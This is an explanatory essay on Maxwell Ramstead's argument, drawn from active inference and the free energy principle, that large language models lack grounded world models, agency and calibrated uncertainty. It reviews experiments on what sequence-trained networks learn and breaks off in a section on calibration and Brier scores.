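# Maxwell Ramstead on Large Language Models and Active Inference

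## Who Ramstead is and the theory behind the argument

Maxwell Ramstead is a philosopher of cognitive science and a co-founder of Noumenal Labs, an American company that develops AI for robots. He studies the free energy principle, the mathematical claim that one can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it inferred their causes. Since 2022 Ramstead and various co-authors have promoted active inference, a related method that treats perceiving, learning and acting as probabilistic inference, as a basis for AI. By 2025 they were also using the proposal to criticize large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that LLMs model words rather than the world, and that advanced AI should instead consist of agents that model physical causes, keep track of what they do not know, and act to find out.

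### From McGill to Noumenal Labs

Ramstead trained in philosophy at McGill University in Montreal. The doctoral thesis, *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), applied the free energy principle to cognition at every scale from cells to societies. Ramstead argued that cognitive systems have several nested boundaries, and that the relevant one depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist at University College London (UCL) who proposed the principle, co-supervised the thesis.

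By the end of 2022 Ramstead was directing the research lab of VERSES, an AI company. VERSES identified Ramstead as the lab's director when it announced that Friston was joining as chief scientist. In CDO Magazine's report of the announcement, Ramstead welcomed a chance to bring active inference to a broader audience. The Pari Center's page *Maxwell Ramstead*, which includes an event from February 2024, lists Ramstead as senior director of research and honorary fellow at UCL. A year later Ramstead was publishing from Noumenal Labs. The University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), the programme for a September 2026 talk, lists Ramstead as co-founder of Noumenal Labs and honorary research fellow at UCL.

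The argument about AI comes mainly from five public statements:

- December 2022: *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a research programme for the coming decade. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (revised version, 2024) were twenty authors, all at VERSES.
- June 2023: *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, by Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023). Ramstead was the last of seven authors, again all at VERSES.
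- February 2025: the *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (2025), subtitled "How To Build A Brain", which Ramstead wrote with Candice Pattisapu, Jason Fox and Jeff Beck.
- June 2025: an interview that Ramstead and Fox gave to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk about the limits of LLMs and the company's plans for robots.
- September 2026: the Twente lecture, "What is the Free-Energy Principle?"

Only the lecture is Ramstead's alone. The groups overlap considerably. Fox co-wrote all three papers, and Beck was machine-learning lead at VERSES before Noumenal Labs, according to VERSES's *Active Inference* page.

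Ramstead has a commercial interest in the conclusion. VERSES paid for open access to the 2023 paper. In *verses lab*, Sakthivadivel, a member of the company's lab, credits VERSES and the Spatial Web Foundation with funding the group's research. The Noumenal white paper ends with markets for the technology, including video game assets, virtual training for robots and financial analysis. Capital Factory's start-up directory entry, *Noumenal Labs*, lists $1.4 million raised and a first commercial partnership, to build robots that manage vegetation on solar farms in Texas. This doesn't count against the reasoning, but it is a good reason to want tests by people without a commercial interest in the results.

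### How a language model learns

An LLM starts as a neural network whose parameters, often many billions of adjustable numbers, have random values. Developers feed it text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of such predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further towards answers that human raters prefer, and towards solutions that pass a check, such as a program that runs or a sum that comes out right. Ramstead and colleagues describe the dominant approach in AI as next-word prediction, which fits the first stage of training much better than the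 later ones.

Prediction is common to both camps. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) compares a living agent, which must predict its future sensations, with an LLM, which predicts text. The LLM's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while the agent's depend on its own history and the requirement that its future sensations be typical of an organism that is still alive. The agent then acts to make its predictions true.

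### Generative models, Markov blankets and free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), an editorial that Ramstead co-wrote, begins with an example from brain imaging. The signal at each point of a scan equals the sum of the experimental conditions, each multiplied by the size of its effect, plus random noise. Such a model predicts data from causes, and Bayes' rule can be used to work backwards from the data to their probable causes. Working backwards is harder because the exact answer requires a sum over every possible state of the world. Brains and machines therefore have to approximate the answer, and free energy is a score for the approximation.

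The theory also requires a boundary between the agent and its world. This boundary is called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a thing from its surroundings. Given the state of the blanket, the outside carries no further information about the inside. Friston and colleagues give the example of air temperature, which directly affects the skin but not the internal organs. The blanket has a sensory part, through which the outside influences the inside, and an active part, through which the inside influences the outside. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) write in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that one can then read the internal states as encoding probabilistic beliefs about the external states. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution, which need not be a thought that anyone has or a sentence that could be true or false.

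Variational free energy scores such a belief against an observation. In the form that *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) uses, with s for the hidden state, it is

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation, and q(s) is the agent's current belief, the probability it gives to each possible hidden state. p(s|o) is the correct Bayesian belief, the probability of each hidden state given the observation under the agent's generative model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) is from p(s|o); it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. p(o) is the observation's probability under the same model, and its negative natural logarithm, −ln p(o), is the surprisal, which is large when the observation is improbable. (The penalty in an LLM's first stage of training is the surprisal of the next token.) Since the divergence cannot be negative, F is never smaller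 than the surprisal.

A toy agent in a room with a heater shows how the score behaves. Its model gives a probability of 0.8 to the heater being on. The agent expects to feel warm nine times in ten when the heater is on and cold nine times in ten when it is off. The agent then feels cold, which its model gave a probability of 0.26, so the surprisal is 1.347. If the agent keeps its initial belief about the heater, the divergence adds 0.516, and F is 1.863.

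Perception lowers F by changing the belief. The agent comes to believe that the heater is off with a probability of 0.69, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The divergence is then zero and F falls to 1.347, the lowest value it can reach through a change of belief alone. The agent can lower F further by changing what it observes. If it switches the heater on and feels warm, an observation with a probability of 0.74 under the model, F falls to 0.301 once the agent updates its belief. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021), a survey, includes action in the formula by making the observation depend on it. The agent can also lower F by learning, which adjusts the model's parameters.

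In this theory, an agent's goals come from the probabilities in its model. The agent in the example seeks warmth because its model assigns a high probability to feeling warm, not because it gets a separate reward for warmth. A designer who wants different behaviour has to write different probabilities into the model. The example is slightly simplified, because an agent choosing an action cannot compute F for observations it has not yet made. Planning requires a forward-looking version of the score, called expected free energy.

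Rearranging the formula shows that F equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the agent's new belief is from the one it held before the observation, and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the data. Friston and colleagues see this as a built-in Occam's razor, because minimising F discourages an agent from revising its beliefs more than the data justify.

### The principle and the method

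The free energy principle is a mathematical description, while active inference is a way of building or modelling agents, though the two often appear together and are sometimes treated as one thing. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* Ramstead and colleagues compare the principle with the principle of stationary action in physics, and deny that it is a metaphysical statement about what things really are. The free energy principle starts from a stipulated definition of a "thing" and allows a theorist to write equations for whatever meets that definition. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a review by Friston and others, states more bluntly that the principle is "not a falsifiable theory" about how things behave. However, a theorist who commits to a specific generative model makes a claim that data can refute.

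Active inference, by contrast, yields working programs. An engineer specifies a generative model and some preferences, and an algorithm updates the agent's beliefs and selects its actions. Albarracin and colleagues call this an application of the free energy principle, but Kenny argues that the method does not need the principle. For an agent that models the world in discrete states and time steps, Kenny derives perception and action from a single divergence criterion and minimises it with standard machine-learning approximations. If that is right, a successful active inference robot would lend little support to the free energy principle and would not be much discredited by doubts about it.

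The Noumenal white paper nevertheless relies heavily on the principle. Ramstead and colleagues write that anything that continues to exist in an environment must come to represent that environment, and they conclude that human-like machine intelligence needs a model of the physical world in which humans live. This premise is stronger than the wording of *On Bayesian Mechanics*, where such systems only "look as if" they hold beliefs about their surroundings. It is also too broad, since Friston and colleagues extend the same reasoning to everything "from rocks to rockstars". If a rock models its environment just by persisting, so does a rack of servers running an LLM, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one AI design over another. The case against LLMs has to rest on what they learn in training and how they then behave, which are questions for experiment.

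In the abstract for the Twente lecture of 17 September 2026, Ramstead proposes to explain why the principle can be extremely useful and also why, in some respects, it has "yet to live up to the hype". Ramstead lists what people have taken the principle to be, including an empirical law, a theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind, a theory of consciousness and a theory of meaning, and remarks that these can hardly all be true. Ramstead attributes to detractors the harsher charge that the principle explains data only after the fact. One recent critic is Kathryn Nave, who argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the framework is inadequate for explaining living organisms, according to New Books Network's summary. The abstract mentions AI only as one of the fields into which the principle has spread. It retracts nothing about language models, but it is in some tension with the white paper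 of nineteen months earlier, which presented its inference from the principle as "not mere speculation".

### The argument in steps

The case against LLMs and for active inference is spread across the co-written papers and the interview. It can be arranged in five steps, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. LLMs lack grounding, the connection between a system's internal states and the things in the world that they are about. They learn from language, and language is a poor record of the physical world. This is the position of Ramstead, Pattisapu, Fox and Beck in the white paper, and of Ramstead and Fox in the interview.
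2. LLMs lack agency. A model represents data, whereas an agent also acts on the process that generates the data and learns from the result. The distinction is again from the white paper.
3. LLMs lack reliable uncertainty. Albarracin and colleagues made the claim in 2023 about machine learning in general: most systems do not represent how unsure they are, especially about their own parameters, and so cannot report how much confidence their answers deserve.
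4. Active inference supplies all three. The agent has an explicit model of the causes of its observations, holds its beliefs as probabilities, and chooses actions partly for what they will teach it. Friston, Ramstead and their VERSES colleagues laid out most of this in 2022, and the white paper added the demand that the model consist of physical objects and their interactions.
5. The resulting systems are easier to explain and safer. For Albarracin and colleagues the gain in explanation comes from a generative model whose parts carry labels that an auditor can read. The white paper supplies the link to safety: people and machines that represent the world in the same format can understand one another, and its four authors regard that shared format as a prerequisite for "authentic alignment".

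## The claim that language models lack a grounded world model

Ramstead and colleagues describe today's AI systems as "word models, rather than world models". They claim that an LLM represents how words relate to one another, whereas a person represents objects that move, collide and break.

### From words to objects

Ramstead and colleagues consider language a poor representation of both the physical world and human thought. Most species manage without it. People's explanations of their own behaviour are among the least reliable data in psychology experiments, and are often rationalisations after the fact. On their account, scientists made progress only by creating a mathematical language that describes reality more precisely than intuition does. Current AI systems nevertheless map every kind of data onto verbal labels, and so take on the weaknesses of language.

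If whatever persists must model its surroundings, a single cell must model the chemistry that matters to it, and the ancestors of humans must have modelled medium-sized objects that obey Newton's laws. Ramstead and colleagues infer that human thought consists of simple physical models, which people combine to think about harder things. As evidence, they cite very young children's grasp of physical objects and people's habit of explaining unfamiliar things by physical analogy, as when a teacher compares curved spacetime to a rubber mat under a heavy ball. On this view, a machine would need to build its representations from the same simple models to understand people and make sense to them.

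In their 2025 interview, Ramstead and Fox compared LLMs to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall. An LLM processes text and images that represent the world but has no contact with the world itself. On this view, its only connection to reality is through its human users, who can check its answers against the world. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because brains also work from indirect evidence. The white paper itself acknowledges that people experience the world only indirectly and that their senses can mislead them. The more important question is how much of the world a system can reconstruct from indirect evidence.

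The premise about language is also too weak to support the argument. Animals can understand their surroundings without language, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot learn about the world from language. LLM training text also includes equations, computer code and tables of measurements, so it contains much of the mathematical language that Ramstead and colleagues credit with scientific progress.

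A better version of the premise concerns the order of learning. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), humans first acquire world models by interacting with their physical and social environment, and language builds on those models. Current AI development goes in the opposite order. The order does seem to matter for some skills. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2026) that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physics of contact. Little of that is written down. But this claim is narrower than the one about word models, since a system could be clumsy and still correctly represent what happens when a cup falls.

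### Models built from objects

Ramstead and colleagues want the basic unit of an AI system to be a model of a physical thing instead of an artificial neuron. A model of a basketball would describe how it bounces and how someone can hold or throw it, but not the polymer chains in its skin. In their other example, anyone who knows the temperature, pressure and density of a volume of gas can predict its effect on its surroundings, and would gain nothing from knowing each particle's position. An object's type depends only on what happens at its boundary, the Markov blanket, so two objects with different insides are the same type if they behave identically there.

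The interactions between objects are sparse: each object affects only a few others at a time. They share a common format, modelled on forces in mechanics, which is supposed to make the models composable. With 1,000 types of object, there are nearly 500,000 possible pairs of different types, far too many to learn one by one. If every model represents effects as forces, the system can predict how two objects will interact without having observed them together.

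Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that looks for such objects in data. The input is a recording of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. For every element at every moment, the algorithm infers a label: environment, boundary or interior. It also infers three sets of summary variables, s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior, together with the rule by which they change. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the rule is linear:

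(s, b, z) at the next step = A · (s, b, z) + B + noise

A is a matrix of influences and B is a constant. The algorithm sets the entries of A that would link s directly to z to zero, so the environment and the interior can affect each other only through the boundary. A similar restriction applies to the labels, since an element must belong to the boundary before it can pass from the environment to the interior.

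The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables, then updates the model's parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each of four simulated systems. They kept the run with the highest lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, or equivalently the lowest variational free energy.

| Simulated system | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
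| Newton's cradle: five hanging balls that pass on momentum | Most often, the moving balls as the object, the still balls as the environment and the colliding balls as the boundary |
| A burning fuse, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points | The flame as the object, with a boundary at its front and back |
| The Lorenz attractor: a point moving chaotically between two loops | One loop as the object, the other as the environment and the crossing as the boundary |
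| A cell-like cluster of particles | Five objects: the initial disorder, two stages of a membrane and two stages of a nucleus |

The fuse is the most impressive case because critics had argued that Markov blankets could not describe things like flames, whose matter changes from one moment to the next. An older method, which assumes fixed boundaries, always picked out the middle ball of Newton's cradle, however the balls were moving. But the new algorithm was less consistent than the table suggests. On some runs it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, although those runs scored worse. The Lorenz system has only one moving point, so the "object" there is a phase of its motion.

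A larger problem, which Beck and Ramstead acknowledge, is that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". Its linear rule treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon become uninformative. Prediction comes first in the white paper's list of what a good scientific model provides. The algorithm can divide a recording into parts, but a robot could not yet use it to plan.

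It also resembles existing AI more than the contrast between neurons and physical models implies. Beck and Ramstead observe that unrolling its alternating steps into a neural network produces a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind LLMs, with some added structure.

### Whether the free energy principle supports the design

The free energy principle (FEP) does not specify which objects the algorithm should find. Every microscopic element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so any large system contains an enormous number of blankets, most of them uninteresting. Beck and Ramstead use Occam's razor to choose among them, preferring the division that gives the simplest account of the whole system. They write that to model interesting things, one must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself".

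Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, had raised a broader objection two years earlier. *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (Byrnes, 2023) is about brains. The principle applies equally to bacteria and humans, and Byrnes concludes that it is probably a bad starting point for explaining how human brains work. The claim that an agent learns an internal model of its environment is a separate hypothesis, which may be false. Byrnes imagines a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. The principle would apply to this organism as to any other living thing, even though the organism would have no machinery for learning about its surroundings.

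Byrnes also distinguishes explicit from implicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, by producing a signal now that is meant to match a later one. A thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature only in the sense that it keeps the room steady. This distinction is awkward for Ramstead and colleagues because they want machines with explicit models that can be taken apart and recombined, and the principle supports at most the implicit kind.

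Roman Leventov replied within days in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), arguing that the principle's main attraction is its generality. Because nobody knows whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a reinforcement learning agent, a transformer or a swarm, Leventov argued, researchers need a way to discuss goals and agency that covers all of them. Byrnes had also complained of never having seen a concrete claim about the brain that was easier to discuss with the principle than without it. In response, Leventov cited an experiment in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They used active inference to design the feedback and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play.

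Leventov reasonably defends the principle as a common vocabulary. This defence does little to support the case against LLMs, because a framework valued for covering transformers cannot also be a reason to reject them. Leventov even prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it, which is close to Kenny's position.

Another weakness of the inference concerns what counts as an LLM's surroundings. In the white paper, each organism models its own niche. An LLM's niche during training is text, so by the same reasoning it should learn to model text and whatever helps to predict it. Ramstead and colleagues could answer that this is their complaint, but people write about a physical world, and a system that keeps track of that world should predict some of their sentences better than one that doesn't.

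### What networks learn from sequences

Several experiments examine whether networks trained on sequences learn about the world that produced them, though they were not designed as replies to Ramstead. The best-known early ones used the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on transcripts of games, in which each token names the square where a player places a piece. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. In 2023 Li and colleagues, and then Nanda and colleagues, used probes, which are simple models trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the state of the board, which suggested that a network trained only to predict moves had formed a model of the game.

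In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use such a model when they learn something new. They assigned a 0 or 1 at random to each board position, trained networks briefly on a small sample of these assignments, and examined their answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and tend to give different answers for different positions. Vafa and colleagues scored each property on a scale from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

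A transformer pretrained to predict moves on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Without pretraining, it scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining therefore didn't improve the first score and clearly lowered the second, although about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Four other architectures improved on the first measure after pretraining, but all four got worse on the second.

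The networks tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had recovered about as much of the board as its original task required. This is close to the white paper's description of a cell as modeling only the relevant aspects of its environment.

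Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When they searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions, they found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas did not include distance, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

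This result supports one part of the white paper's case, the distinction between predicting data and explaining them. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because this was a small network trained only on coordinates, whereas an LLM's training text includes physics textbooks that state the law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of the task to investigate why the orbit network had failed. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors.

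With those repairs, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it received. Given 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough because Newton's laws fix the acceleration a. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

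r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t. The only unknown on the right is the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network with a longer record can fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve, much as Kepler did.

An ordinary transformer can therefore represent forces without a library of physical objects. However, its designers had to supply the physical assumption that the immediate past determines the future. The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately but represented forces less well, so a designer who cared only about prediction would have chosen it. This partly supports Ramstead and colleagues' demand for built-in structure, though they propose much more structure than a single assumption about time. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they showed that the network represents the force but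 not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task, which was the test Vafa and colleagues had set.

In work presented in April 2026, Michael Lepori and colleagues at Brown University gave several open language models sentences about commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events, such as cooling a drink with ice, snow, fire and yesterday, respectively. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports that the models' internal activity distinguished even improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy. These patterns began to appear in models with more than 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also reflected human disagreement, with the models assigning a probability of about 50% where half of the people surveyed called an event impossible and half called it merely improbable.

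Lepori concludes that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs represent only relations among words. Few people write about cooling drinks with either snow or fire, so how often the phrases appear probably cannot explain the whole difference. But the experiment tested only whether the models can judge if an event could happen, which is much easier than predicting how a scene will unfold.

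### Reference without a body

Even a perfect score on such tests would not show whether an LLM's internal states are about the world or merely match it. The philosophical article *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that they can be about the world, independently of any meaning human readers project onto them. It focuses on referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it stands for, and sets two conditions for it. The internal state must carry information about the thing through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

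Suppose a pattern of activity in an LLM corresponds to rain. People write about rain partly because it rains, which provides the causal connection. Training preserved the pattern because it improved the LLM's predictions, which provides the history of selection. On this view, the pattern refers to rain even though the LLM has no body and has had no direct contact with rain.

Ramstead and Fox look for an LLM's link to reality in its users, whereas on this argument the link can come from the people who wrote the training text. The disagreement is over whether such an indirect link is enough. It seems to be enough for humans in many cases, since people today can refer to Plato only through a chain of texts. But Ramstead and colleagues use "grounding" to mean something more demanding, a model of physical objects in the same format as human thought. An LLM might refer to a basketball and still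 have a poor model of how it bounces. *The Vector Grounding Problem* therefore answers the charge that an LLM's words are only about other words, but leaves open how well the LLM models physics.

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun agrees with much of the diagnosis. He left Meta in late 2025 to launch AMI Labs, a Paris start-up that builds world models. IBM summarises his core argument as being that language models predict text and not physical reality, which limits their use in industries that depend on physics. But his remedy, the joint embedding predictive architecture, is different. It is still a deep neural network. It learns from data such as video to predict abstract features of what is missing or comes next, and its designers do not require it to divide the world into objects with Markov blankets.

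One could accept that text is a poor basis for physical understanding and still expect neural networks to acquire that understanding from better data. A fair test would be to train neural networks and composable models on the same recordings, then test how well each predicts the interactions of objects in combinations absent from those recordings. Composable models should have their greatest advantage on that test, but Beck and Ramstead's algorithm would first have to predict reliably.

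## The claims about agency and uncertainty

Ramstead and colleagues distinguish models from agents because a system could model the world accurately and never act on it. Their ideal agent behaves like a scientist, designing experiments as well as explaining data.

### Passive models and active agents

People use perception to guide action, but they also act in order to perceive, for example by moving their eyes in quick jumps to sample a scene. In the white paper, Ramstead and colleagues describe science as an extension of this loop. Scientists look for interventions whose results would test their causal models, and without such models they could proceed only by blind trial and error. Ramstead and colleagues want machines that do the same. They regard this as the main advantage of active inference over model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment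 and uses it to plan for reward.

Friston applies the distinction to LLMs more bluntly. In a 2025 interview for VERSES's *Karl's Corner*, he said that LLMs can predict what will happen next but have no control over it. To be an agent, he said, an LLM would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, "issue the prompts". Similarly, in the 2022 research programme that Ramstead co-wrote, Friston and colleagues expect AI to be closer to genuine intelligence when it takes the initiative to ask people questions.

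Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues make a related argument in *Generating meaning* (2024), an article on the limits of what they call passive AI. As Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) summarise it in *Predictive Minds*, organisms and generative AI both rely on generative models but acquire them differently. Organisms learn theirs through purposeful interaction with their surroundings, which gives them a core understanding of the world and a sense that some things matter. Their later knowledge builds on both.

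### The loop from action back to learning

Kulveit and colleagues consider this difference a matter of degree. An LLM's outputs already change the world: users carry out the plans it writes, other software uses its text, and some of that text ends up on the web. In active inference terms, the outputs belong to the active part of a Markov blanket. But in 2023, LLMs lacked fast feedback from these effects. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of a deployed model mostly did not enter the training of the next one. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that LLMs otherwise fit the active inference framework.

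In the AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, host Daniel Filan objected that an LLM perceives its own actions all the time, since every token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Kulveit largely accepted this but compared it to a short-term memory whose contents are never stored. An LLM's deeper models of the world come mostly from pretraining, in which it only observes. Kulveit's guess, which he called speculative, was that a system trained this way would have difficulty learning causality well later.

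One symptom is that an LLM can mistake its own output for evidence. If it invents an expert, the invented name becomes part of its input, just like anything the user wrote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people attribute their own movements to an outside force. They expect a tighter loop to improve a model's knowledge of itself. Their example is a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and can most quickly find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

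They foresaw three ways for the loop to close, each tighter than the last:

- A model's published outputs enter the training data of its successor.
- Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the model.
- The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

By late 2026, developers had closed much of the loop, though mostly in separate pieces. A coding agent with tools can run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again, so what it observes depends on what it has just done. A memory file lets it carry a lesson into a later session. Reinforcement learning goes further, because developers have a model attempt tasks and then adjust its parameters according to the outcomes. The model learns from the consequences of its actions, but this learning usually stops before release, and the parameters then stay fixed while the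 model works.

Jeff Beck, another founder of Noumenal Labs, called continual learning one of AI's most critical missing elements in a January interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026). He wants a system that notices when something surprises it and adds a new object to its model to explain the surprise. A memory file does part of this, since an agent that reads its own note about a faulty server will behave differently next time, although its underlying model has not changed.

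An LLM agent that decides which files to open and which web pages to read also meets part of Friston's condition, because it selects its own data, though a person usually still sets the task. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a higher standard in *Transforming Agency*. They require an autonomous agent to be a product of its own activity, to generate its own norms or goals, and to be the origin and sustained source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. Giving an LLM tools helps it only with the third condition.

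Advocates of active inference are poorly placed to use this standard against LLMs, however, because their own machines would have trouble meeting it. Engineers write an active inference robot's preferences. Kulveit told AXRP that without some fixed beliefs of this kind, an active inference system would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable. *The Missing Reward* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that free energy minimisation provides an intrinsic motivation that could replace continuous reward engineering. But it also proposes using LLMs as the world models inside active inference agents. On that proposal, an LLM's lack of agency is a reason to build an agent around it, and the objection to word models cannot rely on that lack.

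### Can an LLM choose good experiments?

The comparison with scientists can be tested directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models released since 2023 eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill would not affect the outcome. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

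They measured how much computation a researcher's experiments used, counting only experiments that must run one after another. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computation counts as twice as good. Jaffe and Sherburn treat this skill as a multiplier on the computation available for experiments, so it is important to forecasts of AI progress.

If an LLM matched the experts on this test, the result would be hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the white paper. Either the LLM would have usable causal models of the systems it studied, or it would be possible to experiment well without such models. The result would also count against Kulveit's guess about causality, unless practice at acting in later training had made up for the initial passive training.

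The test favours LLMs in some respects. Its experiments are computer programs, and LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about machine learning. A robot testing whether a branch will bear its weight faces a different problem. The baseline is also the best of only about three attempts per task. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

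The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. TASTE, a benchmark from the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to testing that skill. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. Its own Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, while guessing would give about 50%.

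ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark introduced in July 2025, is closer to what Ramstead and colleagues have in mind. Players receive no instructions and must discover the rules of unfamiliar games by acting. Barandiaran and Almendros cited it in 2025 as a source of tasks that were easy for people without special expertise and hard for LLMs. That comparison predates the current models by more than a year, so it does not show what they can do.

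### Beck on agents and rocks

Beck doubts that behaviour alone can show whether something is an agent. In the January interview, Beck said that a "purist" about the free energy principle would see no structural difference between a model of an agent and a model of an object. If an agent is anything that executes a policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, then a rock is an agent too. A sophisticated agent differs in degree, in that its internal states represent things over long periods and its behaviour depends heavily on context. Beck suggested transfer entropy as a possible measure. This is how much one thing's past helps to predict another's future, beyond what can be predicted from the second thing's own past.

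In the 2022 programme, Friston and colleagues distinguish agents from non-agents more firmly. They write that rocks are "not agents *per se*", although the inside of a rock does track the fact that its surroundings are below its melting point. Beck's criterion also excludes rocks, since it requires planning and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen under different actions. But an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish a system that compares possible futures from one that follows a very elaborate fixed rule.

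Beck's practical solution is to choose the simplest adequate description. If treating a system as a fixed rule takes a huge number of parameters, and treating it as a planner takes 40, Beck would use the second description and call the system an agent. An LLM that proposes several experiments, predicts their results and picks one is at least a candidate for agency. Beck adds that an agent must be physical, so even a perfect simulation of Beck's brain would only be a model of an agent unless it controlled a body. This would exclude a chatbot, but not obviously an LLM that controls a robot.

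The white paper's distinction is easier to defend if agency comes in degrees. Even a rock interacts with its surroundings, so a system's agency depends on how actively and adaptively it interacts. On this view, the claim that LLMs lack agency becomes a claim about how much they have, and that amount changes with each new generation of tools and training.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

Friston, Ramstead and their co-authors describe several kinds of uncertainty in learning: noise in the measurements, such as a blurred image; ambiguity about what caused them, as with a picture that could show a duck or a rabbit; and uncertainty about the model itself, such as what rabbits look like. They write that non-probabilistic AI encounters all of these but does not represent them explicitly. They also claim that systems "not purpose-built" to choose actions that reduce uncertainty will struggle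 to assign confidence to their predictions, and that users cannot know how confident such systems are.

The 2025 white paper calls for machines that act to resolve uncertainty in their beliefs, but makes no claim about how well LLMs judge their own answers. Friston, speaking for himself in the VERSES interview, went further, saying that an efficient system must quantify, represent and store its uncertainty. VERSES likewise promotes Bayesian methods as a way to measure uncertainty and act to reduce it.

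The complaint about non-probabilistic AI does not fully apply to LLMs, since an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. An LLM asked when a bridge opened may split its probability among "In", "The" and "It" as the first word, even though it would give the same year after each. It may also assign a very high probability to a wrong year that many websites repeat.

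Confidence in a claim is a separate matter, and calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the claims are right. Suppose an LLM gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

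0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

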